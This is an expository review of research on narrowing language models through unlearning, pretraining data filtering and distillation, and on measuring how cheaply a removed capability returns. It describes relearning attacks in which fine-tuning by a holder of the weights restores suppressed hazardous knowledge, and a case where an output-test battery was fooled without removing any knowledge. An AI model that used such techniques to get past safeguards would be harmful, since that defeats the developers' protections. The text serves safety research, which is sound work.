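# Never-learned and suppressed capabilities: data filtering, distillation and the durable narrowing of language models

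## Three ways to narrow a general model, and how durability is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Narrowing one means making it bad at a chosen subject, the forget domain, while keeping it good at everything else, the retain domain. For example, a developer might want a model that writes software and summarizes medical papers but is little help with constructing pathogens. The developer may then release the narrowed model or sell it as a specialist, so it matters whether the model stays narrow when other people modify it.

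A language model starts with random weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, an algorithm feeds it text and compares its predicted probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows. The loss measures the prediction error. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and each update is called a step. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and much that its developers didn't intend to teach it. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and they can also use it to suppress a model's abilities in a particular domain. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too, on whatever text they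 like.

Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, but anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), nobody can then monitor use centrally, users can switch off any external filter, and a release is irreversible. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard. Durable narrowing therefore means that the capability stays hard to restore, even for someone who holds the weights, not that it is permanently gone. That person may be an adversary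 who fine-tunes on forget-domain text to recover the capability, or an ordinary customer who fine-tunes on unrelated text with no such aim.

### Suppressing, withholding, distilling

Suppressing the capability after pretraining takes the least compute. In this method, called unlearning, the developer trains the finished model further to make it worse on text from the domain to be forgotten while holding its performance steady elsewhere. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on English and Korean, then raised its Korean loss from 3.5 to 12.4 in only a hundred steps, while its English loss moved from 4.94 to 4.99. The model no longer shows the Korean it learned, but the capability is only suppressed, and the weights still make it quick to restore. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred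 steps of fine-tuning, often fewer, consistently undid earlier tamper-resistant safeguards.

A developer can instead withhold the data. A filter removes forget-domain documents from the pretraining corpus, or single tokens in the variant that Rathi and Radford (2026) studied in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Then a new network trains from random weights on what is left. Filtering can take little compute; O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1 percent of their training compute on it. The larger drawback is that the developer must decide what to withhold before the expensive training run, and changing that decision means another run. The result is a never-learned capability, in the sense that the relevant training signal never reached the weights. The model may still acquire some of the capability, because the rest of the corpus teaches part of many skills. In *General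 progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games in which no check occurs. At the first check of an unseen game, these models gave the move actually played the top rank among the legal replies about two thirds of the time, nearly as often as models that had trained on checks.

Distillation combines elements of the other two methods. It trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. To narrow a model this way, the developer suppresses the forget domain in the teacher, then distills the teacher into a student with fresh random weights. The student has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer shows in its outputs. Lee and colleagues found that such students relearned the forget domain much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some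 cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This method requires another training run but avoids labeling the whole corpus. The student is hard to classify under the definitions above because the teacher was taught the capability but the released network never had it.

Distillation is already common practice, which makes this route attractive, but the usual version starts the student from the larger model's weights instead of a fresh network. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes removing layers and dimensions from a larger parent model and then training what remains to match the parent's outputs. A suppressed capability could survive this process, so the evidence from fresh networks does not automatically apply.

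### Recovery cost

Recovery cost is the amount of further training a narrowed model needs to match an otherwise identical model that was never narrowed. Researchers report it in several units, which can't be converted precisely into one another.

Steps are the most common unit but the hardest to compare across experiments, because the number of tokens in a step varies. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiments, 500 steps covered about 8 million tokens, or 16,000 per step. O'Brien and colleagues' largest fine-tuning runs took 10,000 steps over 300 million tokens, or 30,000 per step. Token counts are easier to compare. When Marosi and Antal cut the batch size to a quarter, their chess models needed 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps to acquire a skill but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens.

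A token count still leaves out the size of the model, which a count of arithmetic operations includes. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues, 300 million tokens come to about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. That is perhaps half a day on one data-center GPU, or a few tens of dollars at rental prices. The estimate is rough and leaves out the labor of finding 300 million tokens of suitable text, which may well be harder. Still, "resistant to 300 million tokens" describes resistance to a small amount of training relative to pretraining, 0.055 percent of the tokens according to Marosi and Antal.

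Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest filtered model, meaning that a network trained on unfiltered data would reach the same loss on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the compute. This figure compares pretraining runs, not how much compute someone would need to catch the filtered model up by fine-tuning. On that separate measure, they report that filtering is ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

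Measuring how much training it takes to recover a capability also requires an unnarrowed twin, whose score sets the level to regain. The twin should have the same architecture and amount of training as the narrowed model. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over a smaller corpus, so that all models saw 550 billion tokens. Without a twin, a score of 45 percent after fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because the model could have recovered half of the capability, or all of it if it would have scored no higher without narrowing.

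The twin comparison does not establish whether a given relearning time is long. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to relearning time as a measure for this reason. If a capability returns after some number of steps, we cannot tell from that number alone whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught it afresh. An oracle model, trained from scratch on the same data minus the entire forget domain, provides a baseline because its fine-tuning curve shows how fast a comparable model learns the domain for the first time. If a narrowed model learns the domain much faster than the oracle, its weights probably retained some knowledge of it.

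Withholding a skill from a model can look weak or strong depending on the comparison. Marosi and Antal use a network with random weights as their baseline. Their best-trained chess models, never taught to answer a check, acquired the skill with less than 1 percent of the tokens that baseline needed (3 to 7.5 percent counting a warm-up phase), which makes withholding look weak. It looks much stronger when the comparison is with models that had learned the skill and then lost it, since the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those did. In models of web text, that ratio fell to between 0.8 and 2.7 for a grammatical skill, but there the removal methods had not reduced the skill to the never-taught level to begin with.

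A failed attempt to recover a capability at one setting is very weak evidence of durability, because someone with the weights can try many times and keep the best result. A fair test has to do the same. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues ran every recovery at ten learning rates and used the best run at each point in training. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths on a model designed to resist fine-tuning, and got accuracy as good as from fine-tuning the original model.

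The test score may also overstate how much knowledge has returned. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, examined the multiple-choice answers that fine-tuning had apparently restored and judged only 40 to 47 percent of them genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. For one unlearning method, fine-tuning also raised the score on a general-knowledge test, so part of the apparent recovery probably came from a general improvement in the model.

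### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a general model scores 60 percent on a four-option test of the forget domain, where random guessing would score 25 percent. A developer makes three narrow versions: one suppressed, one distilled from the suppressed version into a fresh network, and one trained on perfectly filtered data, which also serves as the oracle. A tester fine-tunes each version on forget-domain text at ten learning rates and records the best score at each point in training.

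| Fine-tuning tokens | Suppressed | Distilled | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 2 million | 48% | 29% | 27% |
| 8 million | 60% | 36% | 33% |
| 40 million | 61% | 50% | 46% |
| 160 million | 61% | 60% | 57% |
| 240 million | 61% | 62% | 60% |

The three models are indistinguishable before any fine-tuning, so a buyer who tested only the released models would learn nothing about durability. The suppressed model needs 8 million tokens of fine-tuning to recover the capability, and the distilled model needs 160 million. The oracle, which has to learn the domain anew, needs 240 million. The distilled model therefore needs two thirds as many tokens as the oracle, while the suppressed model needs only about 3 percent as many, which shows that nearly all of its capability was still there.

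Those fractions depend on the threshold the tester chooses. At 48 percent, the suppressed model reaches the threshold in 2 million tokens. The distilled model and the oracle cross it between measurements, at about 35 and 62 million tokens by linear interpolation, so the distilled model now needs a little over half the oracle's tokens instead of two thirds. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that relearn a forgotten language, uses the same method on real data, checking accuracy every 100 steps and interpolating to find the crossing. If the tester had tried only one learning rate, and it was far too low, the suppressed model might still have been at 30 percent after 40 million tokens and wrongly appeared to be the most durable of the three.

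### Testing the facts nobody retrained

Durability can be measured by how much fine-tuning it takes to recover a capability, but fine-tuning on the forget domain also teaches that domain, and no baseline fully corrects for this. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem for factual knowledge. They take a set of independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the rest, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on one part of the set, T, and test it on the other part, V. Since T doesn't reveal the answers in V, a model that recovers those answers must still have had them in its weights, and the fine-tuning only undid its general tendency to withhold them.

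The test is based on a strict definition of removal. For example, if unlearning had removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949, the final weights would look the same in a world where the answer was 1949. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero, where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after initial training and U is the unlearning procedure. This means that seeing the final weights would not help anyone guess Y. No one can compute this mutual information for a real network, so accuracy on V serves as the estimate.

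The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with four sets of questions:

- the years of major twentieth-century events;
- exam questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, grouped into categories with little overlap;
- 785 questions from WMDP, a test of hazard-related biology and cybersecurity knowledge, after aggressive removal of near-duplicates;
- birth years for randomly generated names, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

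Each round trained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. Deeb and Roger ran the unlearning on plain prose and did the retraining and testing with multiple-choice questions, so that a model could not pass by suppressing one format. They tried three unlearning methods, set just strong enough that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5 percent. Their measure was:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

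Giving the original model the same retraining matters, because practice with the question format could raise its score too.

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for everything the model had learned in pretraining, regardless of the unlearning method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the question set about years, one method left most of the answers recoverable even when applied so strongly that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25 percent. Each accuracy figure is uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points, which is far too little to change the conclusion.

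For the invented birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent after two of the three methods, which is close to no recovery, since guessing among four options gives 25 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and easy to remove. This is one dataset, and they leave the question open, but the result counts against any evaluation that adds facts by fine-tuning and then shows that unlearning removes them. As a control, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on T and reached at most 31.2 percent on V, which confirms that training on T does not teach V.

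Deeb and Roger built a hard case to test whether a model could hide facts so selectively that retraining on some of them would leave the rest hidden. They taught the birthdays to a model while holding the second half of its layers fixed, then unlearned some of them while holding the first half fixed, so the information had to still be in the model. They also made the model keep other birthdays of the same kind, which forced it to hide individual facts. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35 percent, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

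A high recovery rate on this test shows that the information survived, but a low rate is inconclusive, because each fact could still be hidden in its own separate place. The test also requires facts that can be separated cleanly. The ability to write code is hard to split into independent halves, so comparison with an oracle is still the better test for skills of that kind.

### Taking one domain out, or putting only one in

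Nearly all of these experiments start from a general model or a general corpus and remove Korean, medicine or part of biology. A buyer who hears "specialist" may instead imagine a model that is good in one domain and never learned the others. The difference matters for safety because removing selected domains offers no protection in any domain the developer forgot to remove.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that most of today's domain-specific models are fine-tuned general models, and ask whether they have to be. One obstacle is that a narrow skill may depend on simpler ones that only broad data teaches. To show this, they built a toy task in which a network receives a string of bits and must report whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Each easy version uses four positions, and the hard version combines four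 easy ones to use sixteen. When easy and hard examples were mixed together, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard version. When networks were trained on hard examples alone, none of 40 learned it within two billion samples. They call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars get by without a broad corpus of text. How closely real specialties resemble this task is an open question.

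Michaud and colleagues' results on real text also favor starting with a general model. Pruning a general one-billion-parameter model and retraining it on Python produced a small Python-predicting model with much less data than training from scratch, and with less than distilling into a new network. So the way to get a specialist that needs the least data is to prune a generalist, which again raises the problem of which other capabilities survive the pruning. They tested their Python models only on Python. In their toy networks, pruning for one skill often left another partly recoverable, because the same neurons served both.

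## Why capabilities removed after training come back

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the finished model on a loss with one term for forget-domain text and another for retain-domain text. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

### The main methods

Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget domain. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Gradient difference minimizes

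L = −L_forget + L_retain

so every step makes forget-domain text less probable and retain-domain text more probable. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the first term can keep falling for as long as training goes on. When Lee and colleagues applied this to their English and Korean model, the Korean loss went from 3.5 to 35, while the English loss rose only from 4.94 to 5.08. At a loss of 35, the typical probability of the correct Korean token is below one in a quadrillion.

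Entropy maximization instead trains the model toward a definite target on forget-domain text, a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. It minimizes the distance between the model's predictions and that guess, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability distributions. The Korean loss of 12.4 in the previous section came from this method. A uniform guess over the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45, so the model had almost exactly reached the target.

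Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the vectors that one layer of the network passes to the next. With h for the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ for its value in the original model, u for a fixed random direction and c for a scaling factor, the two terms are

L_forget = ‖h − c·u‖²  and  L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖²

The later layers therefore receive something close to a meaningless constant on forget-domain text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the first version of the method, which used a meaningful direction instead of a random one. It took the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it, and pushed the model toward the novice. The fine-tuning changed only three layers. It used general encyclopedia text for the retain term, because retain text close to the hazardous subject risked teaching the removed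 knowledge again. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, RMU performed worse than entropy maximization at both removing those skills and preserving the others. RMU left 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, while entropy maximization left 80 and 1.3 percent.

Circuit breaking also works on activations, but it defines its target relative to the original model. On forget-domain text, it turns each activation until it is at right angles to the original one:

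L_forget = max(0, cos(h, h₀))  and  L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖

The method is meant to scramble any information that later layers could have used along the old direction. O'Brien and colleagues applied it at six layers of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. They froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, small matrices that add a correction to the large ones.

Latent adversarial training adds an opponent inside the network. Before each weight update, an inner optimization searches for a small disturbance δ to the activations that brings the unwanted behavior back. The outer optimization then adjusts the weights θ so that the behavior stays suppressed even with the disturbance in place:

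minimize over θ the maximum over δ of L(θ, δ)

O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breaking, using four inner steps per weight update. The combination did about as well overall as circuit breaking alone and somewhat better against certain prompt-based attacks.

All of these objectives score outputs or activations on sample text. None measures what the weights still encode, and many different weight settings would score equally well. Fine-tuning starts at the pretrained weights and takes small steps, so it will usually stop at a nearby solution, such as one that keeps the old computation and adds a correction to it.

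### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call the correction learned during fine-tuning a wrapper. If the network learned to compute f(x) in pretraining, fine-tuning often leaves f unchanged and adds a small function g, so the output becomes g(f(x)).

Their main experiment illustrates f and g. They pretrained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, largely to count the letter a. They then fine-tuned them to count b on strings that always had one more b than a, so a network could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and reduced accuracy on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, could still recover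 the number of a's from the intermediate layers.

They also fine-tuned the networks back toward the original task. The networks could count a's again within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had covered both letters well, and after about 3,000 steps if b had been rare. A comparison network that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates.

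Counting b is a new task, though, so it tests removal only indirectly. Jain and colleagues tested removal directly by training language models on simple children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuning them to stop writing twists. A control model had never trained on stories with twists. In the fairest comparison, both kinds of model put a twist in 12 percent of stories before retraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the suppressed model was at 56 percent and the control at 31. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 44, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. These percentages are rough. Nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about sixteen stories per measurement, and some of the other "suppressed" models had barely lost the feature before retraining. The loss curves are better evidence, because the suppressed models'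 loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

Developers normally fine-tune gently, which is partly why the wrapper over the old computation is thin. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and in some settings the higher of these rates did damage the old computation.

Later work looked for the same pattern in unlearning methods, which are designed to erase what a model has learned. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared each layer's activations on the same input before and after unlearning. The activations stayed nearly identical through the first two thirds of the network and diverged sharply only in the later layers.

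*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. Each network had to recognize whether any clause of a logical formula was true, and the first-layer weights show which neurons encode which clause. Gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term, stopped a network from recognizing one clause but moved that clause's weights by 0.002 or less, on a scale where 0 means an identical encoding and 1 means an unrelated one. Retraining on the clause restored recognition in a median of 7 epochs (passes through the training data). Retraining only on the other clauses also restored it within 60 epochs in 46 percent of runs.

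Kodama and colleagues used a related erasure method to test whether random drift could explain that last result, since a small disturbance might undo a shallow correction. They compared the direction of the recovery with the direction of the original erasure. On average, between 91 and 100 percent of the movement was along the same line, whereas a random direction would give about 42 percent for a clause of four variables. The retraining was therefore reversing the erasure, even on unrelated clauses.

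Why retracing is so quick in a large model is the subject of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They took the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-domain text and sorted the directions in activation space by how much the activations vary along each. A few directions carry most of the variance. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along those few, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of the movement there, but much less along the minor directions. Their simplified theory puts the fraction recovered along one direction at about

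1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would need a hundred times as many steps to recover equally far. Ordinary unlearning puts nearly all of its effect where an attacker can undo it most cheaply.

### Matching a model that never learned

A better unlearning objective might leave less of the capability behind, since pushing the loss up or scrambling activations produces strange behavior that no naturally ignorant model would show. The best conceivable target is the oracle model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) had already fine-tuned trained models to copy an oracle's predictions, and came very close with less than 5 percent of the compute of retraining. It concluded that a model with near-oracle predictions exists close to the original in weight space. Because the two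 models are so close, a little further training may be enough to restore the removed capability.

Lee and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, what they call the reference model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. In the second, both models had 300 million parameters. The reference model learned all four arithmetic operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with English text. The oracle was trained for the same 1,000 steps, with more English in place of the multiplication and division.

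They then trained the reference model to reproduce the oracle's predictions, on retain-domain and forget-domain text alike. For each token, the loss was the KL divergence

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the probability that the oracle gives to vocabulary item v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions agree exactly. On Korean text, the student was therefore learning to make the predictions of a network that had never trained on Korean. A second student, with the same architecture and random starting weights, trained on the same oracle outputs. In both cases the divergence fell toward zero.

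At this point the oracle, the student that had started as the reference model, and the student that had started from random weights behaved almost identically. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on the forget domain for 500 steps, with the same ten learning rates as in their other recovery tests.

The student initialized from the reference model regained the capability quickly in both Korean and arithmetic. The randomly initialized student relearned about as slowly as the oracle. This ordering held at every learning rate tested.

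The two students had the same architecture and target outputs and ended up with nearly the same behavior, but they started from different weights. Training the reference model to imitate the oracle did not make the removal durable, and a different output target would not have helped, since none is better than the oracle. The models were small, and in the language setting half of the pretraining data came from the forget domain, far more than any real hazardous subject would take up. The numbers may not carry over to large models, but it remains true that two models can give the same answers and differ greatly in how much training it takes to change them.

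It is hard to certify from a narrowed model's outputs that a capability is gone. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) built a battery of output tests and then tried to fool it by lowering the model's output scores by a fixed amount, which removes no knowledge. The altered model passed the full battery in 12 of 45 test conditions. Failure to recover a capability by prompting doesn't prove that it was removed either. After gradient ascent on the open-weight model Yi-6B, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and five worked examples from the forget set. None of them brought the knowledge back, but fine-tuning can, so a suppressed capability may be out of reach for users who can only prompt the model and still be easy to recover for anyone who can train it.

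### Could fast relearning be mere readiness to learn?

These results have a less damaging interpretation. A trained network already has general mechanisms for syntax, copying and tracking context, so it learns almost any new subject faster than an untrained one. The reference model may have relearned Korean quickly for that reason, even if it had retained no Korean.

The random student is a good control for most of this. By the time of the relearning test, it was also a trained network, with the oracle's command of English and the same outputs as the oracle on every kind of text used in the matching. If general competence were enough for fast relearning, the random student should have learned quickly, but it was about as slow as the oracle.

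The comparison does not control for the students' different training histories. The reference student had completed its pretraining before the matching began, so it had more training in total, and half of its pretraining text was in a second language. This might have made it better at learning any language, not just Korean. Fine-tuning both students on a third language would distinguish this general advantage from leftover knowledge of Korean, because only the general advantage would also help with the third language.

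Other experiments get around the gap by never teaching the forgotten material again. The held-out-facts test of Deeb and Roger does so for facts. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, did it for individual pictures. They trained image classifiers, made them unlearn a set of atypical airplane pictures, and then fine-tuned them on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures climbed from around 50 percent to nearly 100 percent for a wide range of methods, circuit breaking among them. A classifier retrained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning. No amount of readiness to learn explains the recovery of answers that were nowhere in the lesson. (For typical pictures the test is uninformative, because a model that never trained on them classifies them correctly anyway.)

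*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control for language models, using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The score measures how much of the forgotten text a model can reproduce. The table gives the results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over forget sets of different sizes.

| Model | Before retraining | After retain data only | After forget data only | After both |
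|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

The first row contradicts the readiness explanation. After the same retraining, a model that had never learned the facts gained almost nothing, while the RMU model recovered a great deal of text, even from data that did not contain it. This is hard to reconcile with Deeb and Roger's finding that invented birthdays, also added by fine-tuning, mostly did not come back after unlearning. The two studies differ in their facts, unlearning settings and scores, and it is unclear which difference matters.

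In experiments with facts, pictures and invented authors, models that had once held the knowledge recovered it under conditions where comparable models that had never held it did not learn it. The simplest explanation by far is that some of the knowledge remained after removal, although a model's general readiness to learn surely contributes something to relearning in every case.

### When removal goes deeper

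Removed capabilities often return quickly, but not always. *UNO* (2025) ran relearning attacks on image generators after several unlearning methods and compared them with an oracle retrained without the forgotten class. Every unlearned model recovered more of that class than the oracle did on faces, but less on handwritten digits. An unlearned model can evidently be harder to teach than one that never learned, at least on a simple dataset and over a short attack of 50 updates.

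Some newer methods are designed to produce that resistance. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the unlearned classifiers most resistant to relearning had moved furthest from their original weights, and they designed methods that push the weights away. Chen and colleagues object that distance alone is not enough, since random damage also moves a model a long way. Across 30 unlearned language models, distance correlated only weakly with resistance to relearning (a rank correlation of 0.36 in absolute value). A measure of whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set correlated much more strongly, at 0.78. The method Chen and colleagues propose sets such weights to zero. In the harshest column of the table above, one version of it ends at 0.201, compared with 0.742 for RMU. However, its general performance is 0.494 before any retraining, compared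 with 0.596 for the model that never trained on the forget set.

Xiao and colleagues redirect the unlearning into the minor directions that relearning reverses slowly. When they combined this with two earlier techniques, the model scored only 31.6 percent on held-out cybersecurity questions after retraining on the other questions. With plain RMU it scored 54.6 percent, and the original model scored 57.6 percent. General knowledge barely declined. This is the most encouraging result for post-training removal among these studies, but adding the redirection to plain RMU achieved almost nothing (53.9 percent), so the benefit depends heavily on the combination. As before, a low score on a test of held-out facts is also inconclusive.

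Fine-tuning for much longer also wears a capability away. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on English and French, then continued training it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to degrade only later. French returned immediately if it was added back to the training data before this degradation began, but the model relearned it much more slowly if it was added back afterwards.

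Luo and colleagues explained the gap between the two stages using networks trained on an artificial grammar, where it was orders of magnitude wider. The training data drives suppression steadily, so suppression takes time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The later decay comes from random noise in the weight updates, which partly cancels itself out, so decay takes time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time needed for suppression but quadruples the time needed for decay. As a result, short unlearning runs at low learning rates tend to stop after the behavior has disappeared but while the representations remain. Luo and colleagues present this as the explanation for recoverable capabilities in large models, although they found the two stages only in limited cases in code-writing models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

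Relying on noise to finish removing a capability is a poor method, because noise is untargeted and presumably also degrades anything else that the fine-tuning data doesn't exercise. One way to limit this damage is to add a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. In the grammar experiments, that penalty left the initial suppression unchanged but could preserve the representations of the deleted rules, so a developer who used it to protect general performance could also protect the unwanted capability.

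## Filtering documents before pretraining

Fine-tuning tends to leave old knowledge in the weights, so a developer who doesn't want a model to have certain knowledge can try keeping it out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this at an unusually large scale for public research. In a project called Deep Ignorance, they trained language models on a web corpus after removing most of the text about hazard-related biology, then tried to teach the models the missing subject. For comparison, they used an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and copies of that model that they had narrowed by circuit breaking.

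Such experiments are rare because each variant of the filter needs its own pretraining run. A $476,000 computing contract covered the runs for this project. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this work but do not share the details of their pretraining. OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, no developer that mentions such filtering has explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how well it worked.

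### Building the filter

The pretraining corpus, a collection of English web pages, had about 410 million documents. Running a large language model over all of them would have cost too much, so O'Brien and colleagues first searched for keywords, then ran a small classifier on the documents the search flagged.

The researchers built the keyword list from papers that the creators of the WMDP test had marked as covering knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B went through about 15,000 of these papers and extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. It then classified each term, taken alone, as related to biological risk or not. The researchers also compared the marked papers with papers on general biology and kept a term only if the marked papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. This left 6,178 terms. Many are names of viruses,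 cell lines and laboratory reagents, but the list also includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics".

Because such terms also appear in harmless text, the search flags a document only if it contains two or more of them. It flagged about 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. On a labeled test set of papers and web pages, the search caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

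The classifier is meant to clear some of those false alarms. It is ModernBERT-Large, a small network that sorts text into categories instead of generating it, fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents. The expert-labeled examples were nearly all scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, an exam or a news article. So the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and they added about 75,000 web documents labeled by Llama 3.3. The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is very strict, since the same pipeline removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents with a threshold of 0.5.

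Training had two phases, and the filters differ only in the second. The first phase used 500 billion tokens of web text. The second, called annealing, restarted the learning rate schedule and used 50 billion tokens, half of them fresh web text and the rest academic text and worked instructions. The strong filter removes every document the keyword search flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in annealing. The weak filter works the same way in the first phase but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96 percent of the documents. To keep the amount of science similar, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the search had flagged but the classifier had approved.

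All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. Each run took about five days on 128 data-center GPUs. The annealing data held more science than usual, because the filter's effect would show only if the unfiltered model learned a good deal of biology. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scores 72 percent. The Deep Ignorance models also didn't get the instruction fine-tuning that assistants get, so they can answer test questions but can't hold a conversation.

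### A test with guessable answers

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50 and 55 percent. A model can therefore score well above chance on this test without any relevant knowledge, which would make any removal method look less effective than it is.

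The researchers made two corrected versions. For the robust version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. In the fill-in version, the model receives only the question, and the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusted for the answer's length. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. This version excludes questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, leaving 1,076.

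| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust version | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 34.0% | 26.8% |

On the fill-in version, the filtered models score at or near chance. On the robust version, they still score 9 to 10 points above chance, compared with 18 points for the unfiltered model, so filtering removed only about half of the margin.

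The fill-in version is probably the better guide, because the robust version still contains hints. The robust version excludes only the questions that all three guessers got right, so a question that two of them guessed stayed in. The published scores imply that the three models still answer 27 to 34 percent of the remaining 868 questions correctly without seeing the question. The filtered models, which do see the question, score 34 to 35 percent, hardly better than the best guesser. But the fill-in version is hard even for the unfiltered model, which scores only 11 points above chance, and this leaves little room to measure how much a safeguard prevented.

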